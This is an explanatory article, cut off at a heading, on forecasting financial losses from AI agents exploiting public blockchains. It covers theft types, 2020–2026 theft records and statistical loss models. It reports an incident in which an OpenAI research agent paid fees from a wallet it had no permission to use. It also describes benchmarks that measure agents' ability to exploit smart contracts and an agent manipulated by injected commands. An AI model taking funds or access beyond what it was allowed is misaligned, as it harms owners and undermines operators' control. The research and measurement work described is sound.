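# Forecasting financial losses from autonomous AI exploitation of public blockchains

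## What is forecast and why blockchain losses can be measured

Forecasting losses from autonomous AI exploitation of public blockchains means estimating how much money AI agents will steal from programs that hold funds on open, shared ledgers. An AI agent is a language model that can use tools, such as a command line, to carry out tasks with many steps. Since 2025, researchers have run agents on private copies of real blockchains and measured in dollars how much the agents could have stolen. The amounts that thieves take from the real blockchains appear on a public record, so researchers can check whether losses rise after agents improve in tests.

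### Public blockchains, smart contracts and DeFi

A blockchain is a ledger of transactions that a network of computers keeps jointly, each with its own copy. According to the basic description in *Blockchain Technology Overview* (2019), from the US standards agency NIST, nobody can change a published transaction under normal operation. On a public blockchain such as Ethereum, anyone can read the ledger and submit a transaction. Funds are held at addresses, which are strings of characters derived from a cryptographic key, and whoever holds the matching private key can move them without a bank checking the payment.

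A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain that holds and moves funds without human approval. Decentralised finance (DeFi) is the name for lending, trading and similar services run by smart contracts. A borrower, for example, deposits collateral with a contract, which calculates how much they may borrow. The market value of the assets deposited in DeFi is its total value locked (TVL), a common measure of how much money is exposed. The U.S. Department of the Treasury, in its *Illicit Finance Risk Assessment of Decentralized Finance* (2023), found no generally accepted definition of DeFi. It also found that, despite the name, many of these services have a controlling organisation, which in some cases holds administrative keys.

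When a thief takes money from a contract, the ledger records the amount, the time, and the paying and receiving addresses. It doesn't record the thief's name, the software the thief used, or how the thief learned of the flaw. Investigators can sometimes link an address to a name by combining the ledger with other information. The U.S. Department of the Treasury lists several obstacles to this, including mixers (services that pool many users' money to hide where each coin came from) and the fact that some important DeFi activity happens off the ledger. In February 2025, the exchange Bybit lost about $1.4 billion in what was then the largest crypto theft in history. Fortune (2025) reported that the Federal Bureau of Investigation named North Korea as the thief.

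Marino and Juels (2025) point out in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* that because addresses do not identify who controls them, observers have trouble telling an agent's transactions from a person's. This makes it hard to study how much harm agents do. A researcher can read from the ledger how much left a contract, but needs other evidence to learn whether an AI took it.

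### Types of theft

A code exploit is a theft through a flaw in a smart contract. In November 2025, for example, an attacker used a rounding error in the code of Balancer, a trading service, to take more than $120 million. Xiao, Killian and colleagues give this example in their work testing AI agents on smart contracts, a project of the MATS research programme and the AI company Anthropic. The Treasury separately counts flash loan attacks, in which the attacker borrows a large sum for a single transaction. These attacks also exploit a contract's logic, and the distinction is unnecessary for most purposes.

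A key compromise is a theft through stolen credentials, stolen signing keys or a breached company system. The software on the blockchain may work as intended, since it receives a valid signature. The victim can still be a DeFi service. People linked to North Korea took about $620 million from the Ronin bridge, a service for moving assets between blockchains, after sending an engineer a PDF file that contained malware. DeFi thefts therefore include both key compromises and code exploits, and a record that sorts thefts by victim will mix the two.

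In a scam against individuals, the victim hands the money over, as happens with fake investment platforms and projects whose founders disappear with the deposits. Americans reported more than $11.3 billion in crypto-related losses to the FBI for 2025, in 181,565 complaints, according to FOX 29's *Crypto fraud tops FBI's annual crime report*. The blockchain analytics firm Chainalysis counted $3.4 billion in thefts worldwide over nearly the same period, according to The Block's *Crypto hacks hit $3.4 billion in 2025, attacks on individual wallets rise* (2025). A forecast of "crypto losses" that doesn't specify whether it includes scams is therefore ambiguous by a factor of three or four.

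Scams and attacks also differ in how often they occur and how much money they take. *Mapping the DeFi Crime Landscape* (Carpentier-Desjardins, Paquet-Clouston and colleagues, 2023) classifies 1,036 crimes in the DeFi sector between 2017 and 2022. In 52% of the crimes, the DeFi service was the target, mostly through technical weaknesses, and these crimes accounted for 83% of the money lost. In 41%, the people behind the service committed the fraud, which accounted for 17% of the money. In the remaining 7%, criminals imitated a legitimate service to reach its users. The researchers thought the 7% was too low because such schemes often go unreported, and they left these schemes out of their damage figures.

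An exploitation agent is an AI model with tools that finds a flaw and takes funds through it with little or no human help. A code exploit is the type of theft it could most clearly carry out alone, because the contract's program and balance are on the ledger, software handles the whole exchange, and the agent does not have to deceive anyone. Key compromises often start with a person. Fortune describes North Korean operatives who got inside information as employees, and others who sent messages with malicious links. An agent could write those messages and might do much more, but success would then depend on an employee's mistake or on a private network that outsiders cannot copy and study. Xiao and colleagues excluded stolen keys and social engineering from their tests because these were outside their agent's abilities. In a scam, an AI may conduct the whole conversation, but the victim still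 makes the payment, so the loss is evidence of persuasion and provides little evidence of skill with code. Forecasts based on tests of smart contracts are therefore forecasts of code exploits.

### Degrees of AI involvement

"AI theft" covers at least three situations. A person may steal with AI assistance, for instance by asking a model to explain code, but make every decision themselves. A person may set an agent's goal and keep the proceeds, while the agent finds the flaw and takes the funds. Or an agent may act without an operator, either because nobody gave it the goal or because the person who started it no longer controls it.

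Marino and Juels instead sort AI harm by cause. They call both assisted theft and theft by an operated agent misuse. An agent that steals because its aims differ from those its developers intended is misaligned, and one that has escaped human control is rogue. They also include plain error. An agent called Lobstar Wilde sent someone tokens worth $450,000 instead of the intended $100 tip. Another, AIxbt, lost about $100,000 when an attacker fed it commands. AI played a part in both losses but did not steal anything, so forecasters of AI theft should exclude these losses or say that they include them.

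Real cases do not always fit one category. On June 26, 2026, an internal OpenAI research model was working on a crypto trading app and could not get the free tokens it needed for a test. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that the model then paid the fees from a wallet it had no permission to use. The tokens belonged to a test network and had little value. The agent had an operator and a legitimate task, and nobody had asked it to take funds. The case is therefore evidence that agents sometimes exceed their instructions, but much weaker evidence about agents that support themselves by theft without an operator.

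Published tests on smart contracts mostly measure what an agent can do when researchers give it a contract, tell it to find a flaw, and leave it to work. They do not measure how often an agent would try this unasked.

### The quantities a forecast can be about

Two forecasters who agree about the future can still publish predictions that look opposite if one predicts the number of thefts and the other predicts the amount stolen. Five quantities recur in these forecasts.

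- The number of thefts is the count of separate incidents in a period.
- The median loss is the size of the theft in the middle when all of them stand in order of size.
- The total gross loss is the value taken, summed over all thefts.
- The net loss is the gross loss less whatever others freeze, return or recover.
- The loss caused by AI is the part of the loss that would not have happened without AI.

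An invented month with five thefts shows how these come apart.

| Theft | Type | AI involvement | Value taken | Frozen or returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Code exploit | Agent run by a person | $50,000 | $0 |
| B | Code exploit | Agent run by a person | $100,000 | $0 |
| C | Code exploit | None | $200,000 | $0 |
| D | Code exploit | Person assisted by AI | $2,000,000 | $1,500,000 |
| E | Key compromise | None | $40,000,000 | $30,000,000 |

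Suppose the previous month had three thefts, of $1 million, $3 million and $26 million, with no AI involved and nothing recovered. Between the two months, the number of thefts rose from three to five, while the median loss fell from $3 million to $200,000. Gross loss rose from $30 million to $42.35 million, but net loss fell from $30 million to $10.85 million. The amount taken by agents rose from zero to $150,000, or to $2.15 million if theft D is counted. The rise in gross loss comes entirely from theft E, in which AI had no part, so blaming a newly released model for it would be a mistake.

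Even $150,000 may overstate the losses AI caused. If another thief had already found the flaw behind theft B and would have used it the next day, the victims would have lost the $100,000 anyway, and the agent only changed who got it. With good evidence about each case, a researcher can add up the losses in which AI took part. Estimating the losses AI caused also requires judging what would have happened without it, which a blockchain doesn't record.

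Net loss can be lower than gross loss because blockchain transactions are less final in practice than in principle. Issuers of stablecoins, tokens whose price follows a currency such as the dollar, can freeze coins at a given address, and Marino and Juels note that Ethereum has undergone at least one rollback. Chainalysis found, as The Block reported, that DeFi services can now sometimes detect a theft, respond and reverse it. A forecast of gross loss excludes the effects of these interventions, but a forecast of net loss has to count them, so it depends on how long one waits for recoveries.

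The quantities diverge in real data too. In 2025 the number of thefts from personal wallets surged to 158,000, yet the value taken from individuals fell to $713 million, according to Payment Expert's *North Korea-linked hackers stole $2bn in crypto in 2025* (2025). That was about a fifth of everything stolen that year. The theft from one company, Bybit, nearly halved that share, which would otherwise have been 37% by the figures in Asia Times.

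Such swings are typical of a heavy tail, a distribution in which a few very large losses make up most of the total. Across the 984 crimes for which Carpentier-Desjardins and colleagues had an amount, the median was about $354,000 and the mean was $29.6 million, more than eighty times as much. Their data include scams and centralised exchanges, so the ratio for code exploits alone could differ. The 2025 thefts show a similar pattern, with the largest over 1,000 times the median, according to Finance Magnates' *Crypto Hacks, Theft Hit $3.4B in 2025, North Korea is Top Threat*. The total therefore depends mostly on whether a very large theft happened, which barely affects the median.

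### Why researchers measure on blockchains

The cost of a flaw in ordinary software is hard to estimate. If an intruder gets into a company's server, the damage depends on who uses the server, what the intruder does next, how long the service is down and what the repair costs. Xiao and colleagues turned to smart contracts because the funds in a contract have a market price, whereas other flaws require speculative modelling of such effects. To a first approximation, the damage from a code exploit is the value of what leaves the contract.

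Blockchains are also easy to copy. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) explains that on Ethereum and similar networks, the same starting state and the same sequence of transactions give the same result on every computer. Researchers can therefore copy a blockchain as it stood on a given day, run an agent on the copy, and calculate what its transactions would have earned, without affecting real funds. This amount is the agent's simulated revenue. SCONE-bench, the test that Xiao and colleagues built, scores agents this way, and Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) kept the measure when they updated the benchmark in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) also grades exploits by their economic effect on copies of past blockchain states.

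Skill also leads to damage more directly on a blockchain. Victims of many ordinary software bugs can contain or reverse the harm, while *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* describes the losses from contract exploits as often instant and irreversible. A thief who empties a contract already has the money, without the extra step an intruder in a company network needs to turn access into money.

The dollar figures are approximate. A thief who steals a small service's tokens may have to sell them quickly, before other holders sell and the price collapses, so the tokens' market value at the time of the theft can exceed what the thief receives. Sources also report different amounts for the same event. Fortune put the Bybit theft at $1.4 billion, while Chainalysis put it at $1.5 billion. Still, when Carpentier-Desjardins and colleagues checked 50 randomly chosen crimes against other reports, the amounts agreed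 in 47. Errors of this size matter little when losses range from a few hundred dollars to billions.

A more serious difficulty is that the amount stolen depends on the target's holdings as well as the attacker's ability. Xiao and colleagues compared the revenue from exploits with several measures of exploit complexity and found no meaningful correlation. Revenue depended mainly on how much the contract held at the time. If total value locked (TVL) doubles, attackers may steal twice as much without becoming more capable.

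### Capability, attempts and losses

A simple identity separates the parts of the problem. Expected gross loss over a period is

L = N × p × V

where N is the number of attempts, p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and V is the average value a successful attempt takes. Tests of AI capability give information about p, and about V for the contracts in the test. The ledger shows the successful thefts, which is N × p, and the value of each. It gives little idea of N. An attacker can rehearse on a private copy and leave no public trace, and an exploit of a contract tends either to pay at once or not to execute at all, so failures leave no loss to record.

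Capability could therefore rise tenfold while losses stay flat, if few criminals run agents or if defenders use the same agents to repair contracts first. Losses could also rise with no change in capability, if more people attempt thefts or contracts hold more money. Forecasters need to estimate how much the number of attempts, the success rate and the value per theft change after a measured gain in capability, how long the change takes, and how much of the resulting loss would have occurred without AI. If the relation between capability and losses proved stable, test scores would be a leading indicator, meaning that they would change before losses do. Some researchers suggest that thefts from smart contracts could in turn give early warning of attacks on other software, but forecasters would need to estimate that relation too.

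## The record of crypto thefts, 2020 to 2026

Private security companies compile most of the figures on crypto theft, and each decides what to count. For the first half of 2026, their totals range from about $956 million to $1.32 billion, and their counts from 111 thefts to 344. A researcher studying whether losses rose after AI agents improved has to choose one of these series and know what it leaves out.

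### Who compiles the figures

Chainalysis and TRM Labs sell software for tracing funds across blockchains, mostly to governments, banks and exchanges. Chainalysis includes thefts from personal wallets in its annual total, as well as those from companies and DeFi services.

Clients pay CertiK, Hacken and PeckShield to audit smart contracts, which involves searching their code for flaws. CertiK's *Hack3D* (2026), on the first half of the year, includes code exploits, breached wallets and phishing, in which a thief tricks someone into approving a payment or giving up a password. Hacken's *Q2 2026 Security & Compliance Report* (2026) covers fewer thefts, with a larger average loss. PeckShield publishes a monthly total for what it calls major hacks. iFynx's *Crypto Hacks in November 2026* (2026) attributes the mismatch between PeckShield's and CertiK's totals to differences in what they count.

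Immunefi runs a marketplace for bug bounties, the rewards software owners pay outsiders who report flaws. Blockaid sells software that screens transactions for signs of an attack. DefiLlama runs a free public database of DeFi activity, including TVL figures and a list of thefts, and sells subscriptions to its data.

These companies gain when customers worry about theft or credit a product with reducing it. The effect is clearest in what they chose to announce about the first half of 2026. Immunefi announced that losses had fallen below $1 billion and partly credited bug bounties, according to The Block's *Crypto hack losses fall below $1 billion in H1 2026* (2026). Nineteen days later, The Block's *Crypto hacks hit record high in H1 2026* (2026) reported that Blockaid had called the same six months the "most-hacked half-year on record". CertiK wrote that security had deteriorated. The three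 statements are compatible because Immunefi measured dollars lost, Blockaid counted thefts, and CertiK left the largest theft of 2025 out of its comparison.

Immunefi's explanation for the fall is harder to check than its total. Its platform paid researchers about $13.45 million for 837 valid bugs in those six months, but nobody knows how many of those bugs thieves would have found.

Academic datasets tend to be smaller. *The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security* (Beyer, 2026) covers 218 thefts worth about $7.76 billion from January 2022 to March 2026. CertiK counted almost three times as many incidents in 2025 alone. The average loss is about $36 million in Beyer's data and $5.3 million in CertiK's 2025 data, so studies like Beyer's mostly cover large thefts.

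### Losses from 2020 to 2025

Chainalysis's *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025) reports that thieves took more than $1 billion in 2018 and in every year from 2021 to 2024, but less in 2020. DeFi losses peaked in 2022 at $2.62 billion by Immunefi's count, as The Block reported. The theft of about $620 million from the Ronin bridge in March of that year is equal to almost a quarter of that total. Immunefi counted $534 million in DeFi losses in 2024 and $680.3 million in 2025.

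CertiK publishes both dollar losses and incident counts, so its series is convenient for comparing periods. The figures below come from its *Hack3D Q2+H1 Report* (2024), the year-end figures in CertiK (2025) and the 2026 report. The row for the second half of 2025 is the year's total minus the first-half figure.

| Period | Gross loss | Incidents | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2024 | $1.19 billion | 408 | $2.9 million |
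| First half of 2025 | $2.47 billion | 345 | $7.2 million |
| Second half of 2025 | $0.88 billion | 285 | $3.1 million |
| Whole of 2025 | $3.35 billion | 630 | $5.3 million |
| First half of 2026 | $1.32 billion | 344 | $3.8 million |

CertiK put losses in 2025 at 37% above those of 2024, which implies about $2.45 billion for 2024.

The total for the first half of 2026 was 46.8% lower than a year earlier, while the number of incidents fell by one. The drop is due to the theft of $1.45 billion from Bybit in February 2025. CertiK also gave a comparison without Bybit, in which losses rose by about 28%, but this excludes the largest theft of 2025 and keeps the largest of 2026, $291 million from KelpDAO. Without either theft, losses were about $1.02 billion in both periods, so the year-on-year change depends on how the analyst treats these two thefts.

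The compilers also disagree about the total for 2025. Chainalysis counted $3.4 billion, close to CertiK's total, while Hacken's quarterly figures add up to about $4.0 billion. *North Korea stole a record amount of crypto—again* (Garcia, 2025) attributed roughly 59% of Chainalysis's total to North Korea, and Hacken's *2025 Yearly Security Report* attributed 52% of a larger total to it. Both shares come to about $2.0 billion, so the disagreement must be about the other thefts.

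### 2026 by quarter and month

Hacken's quarterly totals fell during 2025, from $2.06 billion in the first quarter to $399 million in the fourth. They then rose to $483 million in the first quarter of 2026 and $764 million in the second.

One scam involving a hardware wallet, a device that stores keys offline, accounted for $282 million of the first-quarter figure, according to BeInCrypto's *Hacken's Q1 2026 Report Shows Where Web3 Security is Still Lacking* (2026). In the second quarter, DeFi losses were $619 million in April, nearly all from Drift and KelpDAO, and about $132 million in May and June combined.

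By mid-June, DefiLlama had counted about 70 DeFi exploits in the second quarter, with losses of $746 million. Hacken's DeFi figure for the full quarter is close, at $750.9 million, but the two may not have counted the same thefts.

Losses rose again in the third quarter. EconoTimes' *Third-Quarter Crypto Security Losses Rise 56.2% in One Tally* (2026) compared three tallies without naming their compilers. The first had $1.28 billion in losses across 268 incidents, up from $820.4 million across 222 in the second quarter. The second had $1.18 billion across 107 incidents, and the third had more than $1.17 billion across about 125. The dollar totals differ by less than 10%, although the first tally includes two and a half times as many incidents as the second.

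Much of this was stolen in September, when PeckShield counted $766.5 million in losses, according to InternetUA's *Збитки від хакерських атак у жовтні сягнули $6,48 млрд* (2026). In one of the September thefts, attackers exploited a software error in Liquid Network, a side network for moving bitcoin, and took 4,000 bitcoin worth about $320 million. They returned $285 million after negotiations.

PeckShield counted 56 major hacks in October, with losses of $6.48 billion, about $6.3 billion of which came from the Binance theft. In November it counted 64 hacks and $268.8 million in losses, so the value fell by 95.9% while the number of hacks rose by 14%. CertiK, however, recorded 34.4% fewer incidents in November than in October, according to Rivas (2026), in *11 Crypto Wallet Breaches Cost $208 Million in November*. Month-to-month changes in the number of thefts are therefore weak evidence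 unless several compilers report them.

About half of November's total was stolen from a bank. Thieves moved money out of an account belonging to the French group Crédit Mutuel Arkéa and converted it to crypto. The bank did not confirm an exact amount, but iFynx noted that the bank accepted the order of magnitude of an outside investigator's figure of $133 million. PeckShield and CertiK both include this theft in their totals, but a forecast of thefts from smart contracts should exclude it.

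PeckShield estimated losses from January 1 to October 31 at $8.6 billion, before subtracting frozen and returned funds. The ten largest thefts made up 92.3% of that total, an example of the heavy tail in theft sizes. Excluding Binance, losses were about $2.3 billion.

### Bybit, Drift, KelpDAO and Binance

In the Bybit theft, thieves tampered with the wallet software that the exchange's staff used to approve transfers, and the staff signed a transaction that differed from the one on their screens. The theft made up 58.7% of the crypto losses CertiK counted in the first half of 2025.

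The two large thefts of April 2026 also began outside the contracts' code. In one, thieves spent about six months deceiving people who could authorise changes to Drift, a trading service on the Solana blockchain, and obtained their signed approvals. On April 1 they used the approvals to take about $285 million in roughly twelve minutes. Drift had no compulsory waiting period during which its team could have stopped the transfers.

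KelpDAO issues tokens backed by deposits of ether, the currency of Ethereum. On April 18 attackers compromised the infrastructure that confirmed transfers of those tokens between blockchains and obtained about 116,500 unbacked tokens. They pledged the tokens as collateral at Aave, a lending service, and took about $292 million, leaving roughly $177 million of bad debt. Hacken attributed both April thefts to North Korean operators and judged that a conventional code audit would not have caught either.

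The theft from Binance, the world's largest crypto exchange, was more than four times the size of the theft from Bybit. On October 29, 2026, attackers emptied the exchange's internet-connected wallets on ten blockchains, most of them within about 20 minutes, according to Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026).

Binance's explanation changed within days. On the first night, the company suspected a single compromised laptop belonging to an engineer, according to *The $6.3 billion Binance hack* (Roberts, 2026). *Binance CEO says 'months-long campaign' led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026) summarises the longer account that the company published on November 3.

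- In June an engineer installed malicious software while trying to set up a popular AI coding tool. Binance replaced the device, but the attackers had already learned about the engineer's colleagues.
- In September another engineer took part in interviews for a job that did not exist, and downloaded an assignment containing malware.
- By October 20 the attackers had begun to extend their access from that engineer's device to two others.
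- On October 29 they reached Binance's wallet tools and used an internal service to sign the first transfers.

The first transfers moved almost $400 million. Another $1.4 billion in bitcoin left after Binance had begun to investigate, and the total reached $6.34 billion. Binance said it lost time because it had to work out during the attack how to revoke the attackers' access. It also said the attackers' methods included compromising its internal AI tools, but this is not evidence that an AI planned or carried out the theft.

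On November 24, Bulusu (2026) reported in *Binance taps Google's Mandiant, others for security audit after $6.3bn breach* that Binance said it had engaged three security firms to review its procedures.

TRM Labs blamed North Korea from the start. The FBI and other US agencies later blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean state group. A North Korean spokesperson denied the accusation.

The estimate of frozen funds also changed, from $3 billion on the first day (Waqas, 2026, *Binance Probes Suspected $5.8 Billion Crypto Hack, $3 Billion Frozen*) to about $2.85 billion in Binance's later figure. Most of the early freezes came from Tether and Circle, the two largest issuers of dollar stablecoins, which blocked about $1.8 billion within 40 minutes of the main transfers. But according to TRM Labs, the attackers still held about $2.4 billion in bitcoin and ether, which no issuer can freeze. Subtracting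 the frozen assets from the $6.34 billion leaves a net loss of about $3.5 billion.

Even that figure may be misleading. Roberts described evidence that the thief quickly deposited stolen coins at Aave and borrowed ether against them. If so, freezing the deposited coins would not recover the borrowed ether, and part of the loss might pass from Binance to Aave's lenders. Binance's customers seem to have lost little. The exchange said it had replaced 98% of the affected assets by October 31, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026).

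### Losses by type

Hacken traced 88.3% of the value stolen in the second quarter of 2026, or $674.9 million, to compromised keys, signers and infrastructure. These causes accounted for 21 of the 67 incidents, with an average loss of about $32 million. Flaws in smart contracts accounted for 44 incidents and $87.7 million, an average of about $2 million.

The same pattern appears in the other 2026 records that give both numbers.

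| Record | Code exploits as a share of incidents | Code exploits as a share of value |
|---|---|---|
| Hacken, first quarter | 28 of 44 (64%) | $86.2 million (18%) |
| Hacken, second quarter | 44 of 67 (66%) | $87.7 million (11%) |
| CertiK, first half | 204 of 344 (59%) | $151.6 million (12%) |
| CertiK, November | 34 of 63 (54%) | $21.5 million (8%) |

Code exploits, the type of theft that agent tests measure, make up more than half of the incidents but less than a fifth of the money, so an increase in them can be hard to see in headline totals. If AI agents had doubled the losses from code exploits in the second quarter, Hacken's total would have risen by 11%, and the increase would have been less than a third of what KelpDAO lost in one day.

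Hacken's count of code exploits rose by 57% between the first and second quarters, but total losses from them barely changed, so the average loss fell from $3.1 million to $2.0 million. Researchers disagree about whether AI contributed to the rise. Second-quarter losses were 67% below the $263 million that Hacken recorded for the same quarter of 2025, so a forecaster who looked only at dollars would see an improvement over the year.

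Phishing has moved towards fewer and larger thefts. CertiK's count of phishing incidents dropped from 132 in the first half of 2025 to 63 in the first half of 2026, but the amount stolen fell by only 10.8%, to $366 million. Four incidents made up about 85% of that amount.

The compilers sort thefts into these types by judgement, and some of the results are odd. CertiK names KelpDAO and Drift as the main causes of the $444.5 million it lists under wallet compromise, but the two thefts total $576 million, so the category cannot contain both in full. In November, CertiK listed $207.6 million under wallet compromise and $60.6 million under everything else. The second figure is too small to include the $133 million theft from Crédit Mutuel Arkéa, so CertiK must have classed that theft from a bank account as a wallet compromise. Without it, the wallet category falls to about $75 million.

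The Binance theft is also hard to classify. The attackers did not have to steal a key, because they could make Binance's own systems sign for them (Security Buzz, *The Biggest Crypto Heist Ever Didn't Need a Single Stolen Key*, 2026). The theft counts as a key compromise if that category includes breached company systems, but a database with a narrower category for stolen private keys would put it elsewhere. A code flaw caused the Liquid Network loss, but the flaw was in the software that runs the network, so a record limited to smart contracts would omit one of the year's largest code failures.

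### Errors in the record

The compilers' totals for the first half of 2026 differ by more than a third.

| Compiler | Gross loss | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| CertiK | $1,316 million | 344 |
| Hacken, two quarters added | $1,247 million | 111 |
| Blockaid | about $1,100 million | 212 |
| Immunefi | $972 million | 207 |

Much of the gap in dollars comes from phishing. CertiK's total includes $366 million of it, and Hacken's includes $306 million of phishing and social engineering from the first quarter. Without these sums, CertiK's total is $949 million and Hacken's is $941 million, both within about 3% of Immunefi's. PeckShield's list of the ten largest thefts of the year also omits the $282 million hardware wallet scam, which would have ranked sixth. The compilers therefore seem to agree fairly well on how much thieves took by breaking into systems, but disagree on whether to include money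 taken by deceiving its owners.

The incident counts do not converge in this way. CertiK's count hardly changed between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, but Blockaid verified about 3.4 times as many incidents in the first half of 2026 as in all of 2025, according to Unchained (2026). That implies Blockaid verified only about 62 incidents in 2025, while CertiK counted 630. Blockaid probably missed or left out many small thefts in 2025, so some of the increase may reflect better coverage. This matters for research on AI because cheaper attacks might first show up as more small thefts, the part of the record on which the compilers agree least.

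#### Revisions

Early estimates of a loss can be off by a factor of two or more. Outside researchers first put the theft from Chainflip, a service for swapping coins between blockchains, at around $4.9 million, but Chainflip's own figure was about $12 million, according to White's *Chainflip loses $12 million to apparent key compromise*. Estimates can also be too high. In June 2026, the operator of a trading bot reported a loss of $15 million, but Hacken noted that the independently verified amount was about $7.5 million. Hacken's breakdown still appears to use the higher number. With the lower one, its total for code exploits in the quarter would fall from $87.7 million to about $80 million.

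Hacken first counted the April 1 Drift theft in the first quarter because of its importance, then moved it to the second. Counting it in the first quarter would put that quarter's total at about $768 million and the second quarter's at about $479 million, while counting it in the second makes the second quarter worse. Researchers comparing losses before and after an AI model's release should therefore use the date of each theft rather than quarterly totals.

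Chainalysis has also published very different totals for the same year. Its 2025 report gave $2.2 billion for 2024. Catenaa's *Crypto Hacks Total $3.4B in 2025 as Wallet Attacks Surge* (2025) later quoted the company's figure for 2024 as $3.38 billion, with 44% of the value coming from individual wallets. Those wallet thefts probably explain most of the difference. Comparing the old figure for 2024 with the new one for 2025 gives a rise of more than 50%, while the later series shows almost no rise.

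Copying loss figures from one source to another also introduces errors. InternetUA's version of PeckShield's ranking lists Drift at $292 million and KelpDAO at $285 million, the reverse of Hacken's figures.

A small percentage error in the estimate for one of the largest thefts can exceed the total losses from a whole category of smaller ones. Published figures for the Binance theft range from $6.3 billion to $6.36 billion. That $60 million difference is more than two-thirds of the losses Hacken counted from all code exploits in the second quarter.

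#### Token prices

Compilers of theft records usually convert stolen tokens to dollars at the market price around the time of the theft. This works well for bitcoin, which a thief can sell without moving the price much, but badly for a small project's own token, whose price may collapse before the thief can sell. When attackers robbed Humanity Protocol in June 2026, they also created 100 million new tokens, and the price fell by 80% to 90% as these reached the market. Hacken recorded a loss of $31 million, but the record of stolen funds leaves out the money that other holders of the token lost.

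Coin prices also affect comparisons between years. The same number of stolen coins is a larger dollar loss when prices are high, so annual losses can rise even if thieves have become no more successful.

#### Gross and net loss

Freezes and returns removed $115 million, or only 9%, from CertiK's total for the first half of 2026. They removed a much larger share in the third quarter, according to the tally EconoTimes followed. Gross losses in that tally rose by 56.2% from the second quarter to the third, but losses after freezes and returns rose by 10.9%. If the tally includes the Liquid Network attack, the money the attackers returned would explain most of the difference.

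| Theft | Gross loss | Frozen or returned | Share of gross loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| KelpDAO | $292 million | $71 million | 24% |
| Binance | $6.34 billion | $2.85 billion | 45% |
| Liquid Network | $320 million | $285 million | 89% |

The recovered share depends on which tokens the thief holds, how fast issuers act and whether the thief agrees to negotiate. These factors are weak evidence of the attacker's skill, so gross loss is the better measure for testing whether capability leads to theft. Net loss is closer to what victims suffer, but the record of a theft last month will understate eventual recoveries more than the record of a theft two years ago.

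#### Losses per dollar of TVL

Dividing DeFi losses by average TVL over the same period adjusts for the amount of money at risk. By Immunefi's count, DeFi losses rose 27% between 2024 and 2025. If average TVL had risen from $100 billion to $130 billion, the loss rate would have barely changed, going from 0.53% to 0.52%. The ratio also removes some of the effect of token prices, because a general rise in prices increases both losses and TVL.

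Dividing losses by total value locked (TVL) in DeFi only makes sense when both figures cover the same services. Bybit and Binance hold customers' money outside DeFi, so their losses do not belong in the calculation. TVL can also count the same money twice, for example when someone deposits ether with a service such as KelpDAO, receives a token in return, and deposits that token with a lender. TVL is also a poor measure of exposure to a key compromise. Rivas gives the example of a $20 million treasury whose everyday signing process can move the entire balance. If the owner limits that process to $1 million and requires independent approval for the rest, the possible loss from one breach of the process falls by 95%, even though the treasury still holds $20 million.

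## Statistical models of how large thefts are

Insurers forecast irregular losses with frequency-severity models, which estimate the number of losses and the size of each loss separately. Since 2024, actuaries and statisticians have fitted such models to records of crypto thefts. They agree that a few very large thefts make up most of the total amount stolen, but they have too little data to determine how quickly thefts become rarer as they get larger.

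### The frequency-severity model

Let K be the number of thefts in a period and X₁, X₂ and so on their sizes. The total loss is

S = X₁ + X₂ + … + X_K

Both K and the sizes are random. If the sizes are independent of each other and of K, the expected total and its variance (a measure of spread) are

E(S) = E(K) × E(X)

Var(S) = E(K) × Var(X) + Var(K) × E(X)²

In the earlier formula for expected loss, E(K) is the number of attempts times their chance of success, and E(X) is the average amount stolen per theft. When thefts range from thousands of dollars to billions, the total loss usually varies far more because of differences in the size of thefts than because of differences in their number.

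*A Framework for Digital Asset Risks with Insurance Applications* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2024) priced hypothetical insurance for eight DeFi services. For a lending service labelled A, it predicted a 2.4% chance of an attack in January 2024 and an average loss of 4.4% of TVL if one happened. The expected loss for the month was about 0.11% of TVL. An insurer that added a 50% margin would charge about 0.16%, but one that added half a standard deviation instead would charge 1.49%, because the possible losses vary so widely.

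The eight services had suffered only 14 incidents in total. Li and colleagues let the chance of an attack depend on a service's TVL, but the effect was not statistically significant for any of the eight. They modelled the size of a loss as a share of TVL. In 540 incidents from 2020 to 2023, services with a higher TVL were less likely to lose everything. However, the researchers assumed a total loss for the 336 services with no TVL data and the 23 with a recorded TVL of zero. Two-thirds of the incidents are therefore total losses by assumption, and the finding about larger services may partly reflect which services had data.

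Their full dataset has 631 incidents from 2011 to 2023, with a median loss of $1 million, a mean of $86 million and a standard deviation of about $1.6 billion. These figures imply a total of about $54 billion, and a standard deviation that high requires one incident of at least $30 billion. No known theft is near that size. The most likely candidate is the 2022 collapse of the Terra stablecoin, which cost holders about $40 billion, although Li and colleagues meant to include only incidents that insurance might cover. Without one entry of $40 billion, the mean would fall to about $23 million, while the median would barely change.

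### Power laws and the generalised Pareto distribution

Under a power law, the chance that a loss exceeds x falls as a fixed power of x. For losses above some minimum m,

P(X > x) = (x / m)^(−a)

Here a is the tail exponent, and a smaller a means a heavier tail. Losses above a threshold ten times higher are 10^a times rarer, so 10 times rarer if a = 1 and 100 times rarer if a = 2. The density, which gives the relative likelihood of losses close to x, is proportional to x^(−(a + 1)), so its exponent is larger by one.

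Real losses seldom follow a power law across their whole range, so statisticians often choose a high threshold and model only the amounts by which losses exceed it. For an excess y, the generalised Pareto distribution gives

P(Y > y) = (1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ)

where β sets the scale and ξ, the shape parameter, sets how heavy the tail is. When ξ is positive, the far tail behaves like a power law with a = 1/ξ. When ξ is zero, the tail falls exponentially, and when it is negative there is a largest possible loss.

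| | Tail exponent | Density exponent | Shape ξ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite mean | 1 or less | 2 or less | 1 or more |
| Infinite variance | 2 or less | 3 or less | 0.5 or more |

If the distribution of theft sizes has an infinite mean, each theft is still finite, but the average recorded loss never settles because larger thefts keep occurring often enough to pull it up. If only the variance is infinite, the average does settle, but slowly, and error bars based on the standard deviation are unreliable.

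### The reported exponent of 1.33

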